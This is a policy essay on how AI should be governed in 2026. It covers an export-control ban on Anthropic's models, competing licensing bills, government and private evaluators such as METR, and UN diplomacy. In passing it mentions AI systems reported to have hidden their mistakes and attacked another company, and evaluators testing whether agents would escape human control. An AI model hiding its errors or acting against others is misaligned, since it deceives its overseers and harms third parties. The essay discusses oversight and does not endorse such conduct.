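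This is a hard case for opponents of expert rule, because an elected president's appointees made the decisions rather than a board of scientists. The lawyer who objected to the panel of scientists said she could not vote them out, but she can vote against this president's party, and he can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time. The government also changed its decision within three weeks, which independent agencies seldom do. If the objection is only that unelected specialists should not rule, the June action is better than a licensing board.

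The action looks worse if the objection concerns consent. When Congress passed the present export-control law in 2018, it was mainly concerned with technology that foreign rivals might obtain. Legislators were not deciding whether Americans could use a chatbot. Lieu's office, which defends the action's purpose, concedes that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Congress also exempted export decisions from most court review and from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments. Those exemptions suit a shipment of missile parts, but for a product that millions of people use at home, they remove the checks that make delegation to an agency tolerable.

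Elections are a weak substitute for those checks when the standard is secret. Voters can't judge whether the government was too strict with Anthropic or too lenient with OpenAI without knowing what officials were trying to prevent and how the models compared. By Matthew Crawford's test, officials earn assent by giving reasons that other people can dispute, and here they gave the public almost none. Even an unelected licensing board would do better by this test if it published its standards.

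The government presumably still relied on a specialist to judge that Anthropic's models were too good at hacking, but the public doesn't know who made that judgment or what the evidence showed. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, as saying that the administration had dismissed the risks and so had hired too few specialists, which left an opaque, "almost vibes-based system". If he is right, removing experts from the process gave the decision to officials who could not explain it, without giving ordinary citizens any more say.

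The June action also gave officials a chance to reward and punish companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that when only the government stands between a company and its revenue, it can extract concessions, which could eventually include limits on speech. In February, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Without published standards, outsiders cannot rule out that the June ban continued this dispute. The similar treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against that, but a public standard would have settled the question. The next president will inherit this power, so conservatives who fear that progressive officials will force their opinions on chatbots should worry about it most of all.

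In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance a month before the ban, McGarry (2026) drew a broader lesson from the February dispute. He denied that winning an election makes officials the people. "'We' did not seek to subdue Anthropic," he wrote, arguing that particular officials had done so for their own reasons. He borrowed Alexis de Tocqueville's idea that a strong private association protects everyone's freedom by standing between the citizen and the state, and he counted Anthropic as one. This is close to Burnham's view that only power restrains power. But McGarry's argument would apply just as well to a licensing law that Congress had passed after a year of hearings, so it supports less government without helping anyone choose between a lawful licence and an improvised one.

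The conflicts of May and June also bear on the dispute between Burnham and the critics of capture. In May, technology leaders acted together to stop a general order that would have affected them all. In June, a single company gave way to a single department. On this small sample, case-by-case decisions favour officials, while general rules give companies a better chance to organise. A conservative who fears managers more than cartels should therefore prefer a published rule, even though companies will try to influence its wording.

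Courts could limit either kind of licence. In TheZvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, looks for the best cases to show that making and using frontier AI is protected expression. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, count as speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set a useful standard in 1965, when it required Maryland's film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and let exhibitors get a prompt ruling from a judge. Under the same rules, an AI licensor would have to defend each refusal before a judge. This would partly answer the complaint about expert discretion, although judges are also unelected.

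### Who would decide under the bills of late 2026

By the autumn many of the companies had changed their position again. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development (Office of Rep. Whitesides). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in September that he was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A follower of Stigler would read that sentence as a warning of regulatory capture. But a limit on the pace of the most advanced work binds the leaders first and lets slower rivals catch up, which a cartel would not normally want.

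The regulatory capture argument can also support regulation, because companies that write their own safety rules already have the control that capture would give them. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it, along with Consumer Reports and Public Citizen.

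By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they divide the work of judging models.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | What the government can do |
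|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Private verification organisations that the regulator licenses | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Private verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican) | Government evaluators who work inside the companies | Set binding standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

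The FRONTIER Act gives the government the smallest role, which explains its appeal on the pro-technology right. Trahan introduced it in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to technology companies, praised the July bill for using the industry's own specialists and letting the Commerce Department step in only against an imminent catastrophe. The sponsors tied the bill's coverage to spending on AI research so that smaller innovators could avoid "unnecessary federal red tape", as a supporter put it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office. This weakens the claim that the bill would shut out start-ups, because a company would need a verifier only once its spending was very large, and the verifier's fee would then be a small part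 of its costs.

This is the bill that intrudes least on companies, but it is less attractive to someone who wants voters to be able to remove whoever makes the decisions. Under the July version, private verifiers made the most important judgments, those about whether a company's safety plan was adequate. An under secretary of commerce wrote the rules for licensing verifiers and could withdraw their licences. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a single line in the definitions created the under secretary's post and had the Commerce Secretary fill it, without mentioning a Senate vote. Voters who disliked a verifier's judgment would have to elect a new president, who would replace the secretary, who would replace the under secretary, who might then withdraw the verifier's licence.

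The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would put fewer steps between voters and the decision. It comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023, and Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. The act would fix one fault of the June action, because Congress would have voted for the power. It would fix the others only if it also required officials to publish their standards and explain their refusals. Supporters of licensing sometimes propose exempting the regulator from ordinary rule-making procedures so that it can keep up with the technology, but such an exemption would give the secrecy of the June action a basis in statute.

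The SAFE AI Act gives the government the most power of the three bills, and it is the only one with Republican backing. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research. Few legislators would know where to set such limits, so specialists would make a choice that affects the whole economy. Someone who objects to expert discretion should find this clause the hardest to accept in any of the bills. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring its own vote on the limits.

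In other ways the SAFE AI Act fits the anti-technocratic view better than the FRONTIER Act does. Government employees would examine the models, and the Commerce Secretary, whom the Senate confirms and the president can dismiss, could block a release. Evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, so they might have had a chance to examine OpenAI's models before the July breach. Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes" and leaves states free to set their own safeguards, reasons that would be familiar to a supporter of subsidiarity.

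Most of the bill's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would begin shortly before the 2028 presidential election. But the secretary could order a company to halt a dangerous model almost immediately. For a year and a half, the department that acted against Anthropic in June 2026 would have clear authority from Congress to do something similar, before the standards for judging its decision took effect.

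## AI safety institutes and private evaluators

The SAFE AI Act would let one government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit how fast AI models improve. For now, the center can't forbid anything and only tests models that companies agree to submit and reports what it finds. Some conservatives still object to it, and even more to private groups that do similar work, so they have to explain how running tests can give an organization power over anyone.

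### How a test becomes a rule

The critics argue that the people who run the tests also choose what to measure and which score counts as dangerous. In their account, officials, insurers and judges have no laboratories of their own, so they adopt the testers' threshold, and a company that ignores it finds it harder to get insurance or sell to the government. They add that nobody corrects the testers, because the testers' staff and funders and the companies they test all belong to the same network.

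Defenders reply that the institutes can influence AI companies but have no authority over them. A company can read an institute's report, disagree with it entirely and release its model the next day, and another laboratory can repeat the test and publish a different result.

An evaluator gains regulatory power when someone else attaches legal consequences to its findings, and a legislature can remove those consequences. Credit-rating agencies are an example. They publish opinions on whether borrowers will repay, and for decades investors were free to ignore them. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to use the ratings of a few recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold, and other regulators wrote similar rules. The agencies were still only giving opinions, but some investors could no longer legally buy securities with low ratings. After the agencies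 gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, Congress told regulators to remove the ratings from their rules.

### The American institute

President Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and has almost no power to compel anyone. Congress passed no law to create the institute, which kept it weak but also meant that legislators had not voted on its purpose.

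The early disputes were about whom to fund and whom to hire. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee complained that NIST seemed ready to fund outside research groups without an open competition. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good and funds much work on AI risk, would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. He got the job in April. So the first people to object to effective altruists in the institute were career civil servants, whom anti-technocratic conservatives usually blame for expert rule.

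About two weeks after the 2024 election, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the incoming chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on American AI policy. He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent, and accused the Biden administration of working with Europeans towards heavy-handed rules. The law he cited covers people who do political work in the United States for a foreign organisation, but it exempts academic and scientific work. It is unclear whether that exemption covers a think tank that briefs officials. Cruz's complaint resembles Yoram Hazony's in that he objected to foreign influence rather than to the power of experts.

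In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said national security had been used for too long as a pretext for "censorship and regulations." He told the center to make voluntary agreements with companies, test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American firms. That September the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives far more often than American models did. The finding may well be right, but unelected specialists produced it by grading models' political statements, a practice that critics of the old institute had feared.

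In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their models before release. The center leads these evaluations, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents the agreements as a sharp change in Trump's policy, but The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) cites officials who said the agreements built on earlier ones from Biden's term. Testing therefore continued despite a new president and changes to the center's name and mission. Julius Krein would see this as support for his view that elections change less than the parties claim. A simpler explanation is that any government would want to know whether a new model can break into its computers.

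The president's June order then assigned the new pre-release reviews to the national security establishment, which presumably leaves the center with a smaller part in the most important decisions. Officials finished a framework for these reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that if the document stayed private, companies that were not at the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without seeing it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies complained. Keeping the rules of a voluntary test private gives the largest companies an advantage that they would not have if the rules were published.

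Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and crime and would not address bias or freedom of speech. Both governments therefore moved away from the subjects on which critics most feared that experts would make political judgments. But the British institute remained a research body, while the American one also took on defending American companies abroad.

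The American center doesn't yet rule as the rating agencies do, because no law attaches a consequence to its scores. The SAFE AI Act would give it real power, so the critics were reasonable to predict that testing would lead to ruling. But Congress would be granting that power by vote, and the lawyer who objected to the panel of scientists has a much weaker case against that.

### The campaign of September 2026

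On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. His example was METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. He committed Anthropic to the idea at once, asked governments to require it of other companies, and compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

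Two days later Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", like climate change, and said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, traced the theme to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. The most prominent, David Sacks, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

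Officials soon named effective altruism as the enemy, and the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains why the movement made an easy target. It grew out of a pledge, started at Oxford in 2009, to give a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. Its members are mostly white, male and highly educated, and about 70 per cent lean left. Many of them work on safety at the leading AI companies. The movement therefore closely fits the anti-technocratic conservative picture of a credentialed class with its own ideology.

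METR drew much of the criticism. In *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, published on the activist site Conservative HQ, Rasley called it "just another group of globalists" and summarised a New York Post article that found many potential conflicts of interest between METR and Anthropic. Unlike Trump, Rasley took the danger seriously. He began with recent cases of AI systems hiding mistakes and attacking another company, and concluded that the people in charge were the problem. He said he would worry less about a model built on the Bible and the Constitution. Conservatives were thus hearing conflicting messages from the president's allies, who dismissed the danger of AI but also objected to the people guarding against it.

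The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes the fullest case against METR. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, by which it means the researchers and officials who pressed social media companies to remove false claims. It applies the theory of a managerial regime to AI safety, arguing that some of the same people have moved into the field and that "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" is using government ties, industry allies and the press to become overseers of the technology.

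The analogy with censorship is weak for METR, which mostly measures what AI agents can do unaided and whether anyone would notice them misbehaving. The foundation also criticizes METR's chief executive for supporting open borders, which has no bearing on these measurements. Her opinions about AI are relevant, though, because METR says openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and people who join a group because they fear a danger may be quick to find evidence of it.

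### METR's money and staff

The commentator Kevin Bass (2026) made the most specific claim about money in a post on the day of Trump's attack. He wrote that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, that the shares had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months, and that METR depended on them. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and that the growing fortune paid for both warnings about AI and the people who would regulate it. Crozier (2026) made a related charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

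METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The donors it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by TED. Good Ventures is not among them. The list gives no amounts and includes "many others", so it doesn't rule out indirect funding.

The critics could have made more of two other names on the list. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt set up. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Schmidt had taken part. If either man has kept his stake, his support for an evaluator that examines Anthropic is a real conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that he has ever asked METR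 for anything.

METR also takes money from governments. The British AI Security Institute is a donor, and the European Union's AI Office has a contract paying METR to help develop methods for assessing loss of control. Cruz might reasonably be more troubled by this contract than by a British think tank's briefings. The AI Office enforces a law under which companies can face large fines, so a private American group is helping to shape tests that may carry legal consequences. METR's critics focused on its staff's views about gender and borders and said much less about the contract, though it fits their theory better than any other evidence on record.

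Evaluators, government and AI companies have many staff links. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Until he joined the government in 2024, he was also a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit.

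The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve such groups. He calls the fear of extinction a crank claim and isn't part of the Trump campaign. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* examines the forum's conflict-of-interest rules, which cover working for a company while testing it but not recent jobs or pending offers. A leading science journal asks its authors about the previous four years. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was in talks about a job there, but the answer on the conflict-of-interest form was still "No".

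These conflicts of interest are ordinary and have standard remedies, such as longer disclosure periods and a rule that people discussing a job recuse themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. METR would meet that condition more easily than Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator. Accenture would struggle to meet it because Accenture and Anthropic announced a large partnership in 2025 to sell Anthropic's AI to businesses.

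None of these links shows that METR controls Anthropic. Burnham looked for control in the power to hire and fire, which Anthropic holds over METR. Gyges writes that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government. This weakens the charge that METR is a new ruling class, but makes it more plausible that the company has tamed its evaluators. Critics who make both charges need to explain which organization controls the other.

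METR's published work gives some evidence on the second charge. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access and then redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so and to publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A group on the company's payroll would be unlikely to publish that. The disagreement was mild, though, and a better test will come if METR ever reports something that would prevent an Anthropic product launch.

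Making evaluators independent wouldn't make their judgments more certain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "to put it generously, nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). There is no settled method for finding out whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so outsiders can't check an evaluator's verdict as they could check a chemical measurement. She concludes that the evidence must be public. Public evidence is also the best answer to Bass, since readers who can see it have less need to know who paid for it, but Anthropic's redactions keep some of it hidden.

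METR has to compete with AI companies for people who understand the latest AI research, according to its founder, Beth Barnes. A government that built its own team of evaluators would probably recruit from the same few offices in San Francisco, so ending METR's role would not end the revolving door. Opponents of AI companies also dislike this closeness. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants people outside effective altruism to lead the resistance to AI.

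### Who promoted the backlash

The network argument also applies to the campaign's own backers. Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on the site Model Republic. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticizing METR. Each had existed for some time but became much more common after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that had 173 million views within weeks.

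Johnston found that much of the material came from, or spread through, an overlapping set of accounts belonging to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, *All-In* (a podcast Sacks co-hosts) and political groups linked to the industry. One of these groups, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

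Johnston chose his keywords and accounts because they carried the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of the criticism of AI safety came from the industry. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics have no known industry ties, that a few are on the left, and that the groups warning about AI are also well funded. His evidence supports the conclusion that interested parties amplified the backlash, but it doesn't show that they directed it, just as Tallinn's donations don't show that he directs METR.

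By the same standard, each side has rich donors, overlapping staff and a shared outlook, so readers should be less impressed when either side's ties are revealed. Neither side's list of donors can show whether METR's measurements are any good, the question the campaign was meant to settle.

### The president as guardrail

In posts on 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country has one. As proof, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

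A good argument for relying on the president goes back to Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in 1788 that the public can hold one executive to account more easily than a council whose members blame one another. If a president dismisses the dangers of AI and a disaster follows, voters will know who said there was no danger. They can't hold METR, a private evaluator, to account in the same way. Antonin Scalia's early defence of federal agencies similarly relied on the fact that they answer to an elected president.

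Trump based his claim to authority on being strong and clever, not on having won an election. Estlund rejected the idea that superior judgment gives experts authority, and Trump's claim relies on the same idea. Trump could answer that the voters chose him, but an elected president who was foolish would have the same right to decide, so Trump's intelligence adds nothing to that right.

The claim also undermines itself, because a country whose only guardrail is a strong and smart president has none when it elects a weak or foolish one. Voters also can't punish Trump for a mistake at the next presidential election, because the Constitution bars him from being elected a third time. Popular control of AI would require something that lasts longer than one man's judgment, such as a published rule that Congress can amend and whose use officials have to justify. The action against Anthropic, his own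 example, had no published standard.

A president who relies on personal judgment still depends on experts. He can't test whether a model helps an amateur make a nerve agent, so he has to believe somebody, and without a formal process he can pick whomever he likes. On the day of the posts, the president called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the *All-In* conference, and they agreed that people were too alarmed. Huang, whose company sells the chips on which most advanced AI runs, is unelected, like the staff of METR, and has far more money at stake.

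Trump also wasn't clearly speaking for the people against the experts. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The public can be wrong, and a president may properly say so, but he can't then also present his view as the people's revolt against an elite.

Fifteen days after the posts, the president accepted outside evaluators. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*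 (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The president had handed evaluation back to the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, had described a search for evaluators whom people would trust, but the accord lets companies choose their own, and no law requires them to act on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, cites the accord and announces that a METR team has begun working inside the company. By the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted Congress to write embedded evaluators into law. Unless such a law specifies who appoints and dismisses the evaluators, the companies will still decide.

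## Treaties, summits and the United Nations

Six days before AI companies signed the White House accord on outside evaluators, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the line. Administration officials had been making the same complaint for a year and a half.

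National conservatives like Hazony object to bodies that can overrule an elected government. Little in international AI policy has that power. The EU's AI law does, since it binds every member state. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI, but countries can leave it and can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Joe Biden's administration signed it in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it. The rest of international AI policy consists of talks, reports and declarations, and most of the American dispute has been over these.

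### Vance in Paris

Britain held the first AI summit in 2023, and the United States and China both signed its declaration on the risks of advanced models. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) recalls Vice President Vance's statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Vance argued that heavy rules would stifle a young industry. He also argued that large companies might ask for safety regulation to protect themselves, which is Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

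Only the complaint about foreign governments concerns sovereignty, and Vance's position there went against it. If the French parliament passes a law on how Google treats people in France, a follower of Hazony should defend France's right to enforce it. Vance also asked for international regimes that would encourage the creation of AI instead of strangling it, so he did not reject international rules altogether.

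The United States then declined to sign the closing statement, in which about sixty countries, including China and India, called for AI to be open, inclusive, safe and sustainable. The statement had no legal force, so signing it would not have reduced the government's authority. Britain also declined to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its officials wanted the statement to be clearer about how global governance would work in practice and to cover national security more fully.

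### Kratsios in New Delhi

Kratsios gave a fuller official version of the objection in New Delhi a year later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told governments not to trade their capacity to innovate "for the self-satisfaction of technocrats". In the theory behind this objection, Burnham and Francis argued that managers gain jobs and power when organisations grow. Kratsios says only that experts enjoy regulating, and he doesn't name any.

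Kratsios said that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance keep up an atmosphere of fear, that obsessions with risk become excuses for "bureaucratic management and centralization", and that the result could be tyranny. His example was nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades out of fear. This is a short version of the argument that risk regulation enlarges expert power, and the tyranny he described resembles the one-world state that Peter Thiel warns about.

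Nuclear power is a poor example for a speech against global governance, because if fear deprived humanity of a good technology, national democracies were mostly responsible. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011, and Germany's parliament voted to close the country's reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the main international body in the field, sends inspectors around the world and also promotes nuclear power.

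Kratsios also told his audience to avoid international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This applies Hazony's sharp choice between independent nations and empire to AI, and it leaves out treaties like the Montreal Protocol, whose members accept real duties and can withdraw. It also creates a difficulty for Kratsios, because a purely symbolic effort can't threaten anyone's self-determination, so a critic can't consistently object to the same UN forum on both grounds.

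Kratsios reasoned that AI governance should serve "particular people, and so it must be local". A Catholic who believes in subsidiarity might agree, but would ask whether the states should govern AI too. Two months earlier, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so by "local" Kratsios meant national. A national conservative can defend that position, since Hazony treats the nation as the unit that governs itself, but can't base the defense on people's particular needs, because Texans and Californians have different needs too.

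At the same summit the United States signed the Delhi Declaration, along with about ninety countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. Brookings notes that the text refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and concludes that Washington may accept such cooperation while opposing binding rules and new bodies. That position would be coherent and close to the one national conservatives set out in 2022, but it doesn't explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris text, which was also non-binding.

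### Sovereignty as the use of American technology

Kratsios spent much of the New Delhi speech selling American technology. He defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" and offered chips, data centres and models. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the infrastructure. To help buyers, he announced loans, a programme to bring foreign companies into the American supply chain, and a technical branch of the Peace Corps.

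Kratsios had a good reason for the definition, since no country can make every component of an AI system itself. A report by Brookings and a European think tank reached the same conclusion. It recommended "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies the foreign suppliers it depends on and spreads the risk among them. Kratsios instead advised relying mainly on the United States.

Burnham's test of ownership is who can keep others out, and the offer looks less attractive by that test. An Indian hospital that had built its records system on one of the models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 would have lost the model for nineteen days because of a decision by American officials, whom Indians cannot vote out. Kratsios could answer that buyers can also run open models on their own machines, and that nobody in Washington can switch those off. But open models protect a country only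 to the extent that it doesn't depend on the companies' closed ones.

The models were still unavailable on 25 June, when the State Department presented its Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, criticized "digital sovereignty", the wish to control every layer of the technology at home. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, measured by a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. By this measure, a poor country that contributes to none has no sovereignty to lose when others overrule it.

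Hazony asks whether outsiders can impose laws on a nation, and neither American definition covers this. A government could buy all its chips from Nvidia and join a UN treaty, or it could refuse both.

### A panel that writes reports

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the clearest test of the sovereignty objection. Its forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report that summarises existing research. They can't make rules, inspect laboratories or demand documents, so the panel has about as much international authority as weather services that pool their observations.

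The General Assembly agreed the panel's terms by consensus in August 2025. The United States let them through, although it was willing to object alone. That same morning it demanded a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

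In February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The panel has no power to regulate, but the American delegate, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), she urged the organisation to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" new technology.

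Other delegates raised problems that do apply to a body of this kind. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The British delegate asked the members to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure. The EU's speaker called the panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy". The panel gives no orders and so needs no right to rule, so she can only have meant that people must have reason to believe it. The American objection, as the UN summarised it, included no request for these safeguards, although critics of expert rule might have been expected to ask for them.

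The best argument for the American vote is that reports can have legal consequences later. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied heavily on figures from the UN's climate panel, which, like the AI panel, only writes reports. Something similar could happen with AI. But the judges were Dutch and were applying a human rights treaty that the Netherlands had ratified. As with the credit-rating agencies, the consequence came from an institution that had chosen to rely on the experts. Congress can tell American courts and agencies not to treat the AI panel's findings as binding, whoever sits on the panel.

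Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN's scientific panel on AI would let countries "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity, according to the Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). In September the panel's members published a brief on AI agents that covered the Hugging Face breach. Without the panel, a government with no testing office would have to rely on the company or on officials in a more powerful country for such an account. The panel may therefore make weak states less dependent on foreign judgment.

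### Russia's draft resolution

In another UN vote in late November 2026, the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft expressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue and affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. The EU voted with the United States against it, which seemed to show that much of the West was coming round to the American view.

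EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's release, gives the reasons for the split. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The American delegate said the text favoured particular technologies. According to Russian accounts, the dispute was about open-source software. None of these objections was about the UN overruling an elected government.

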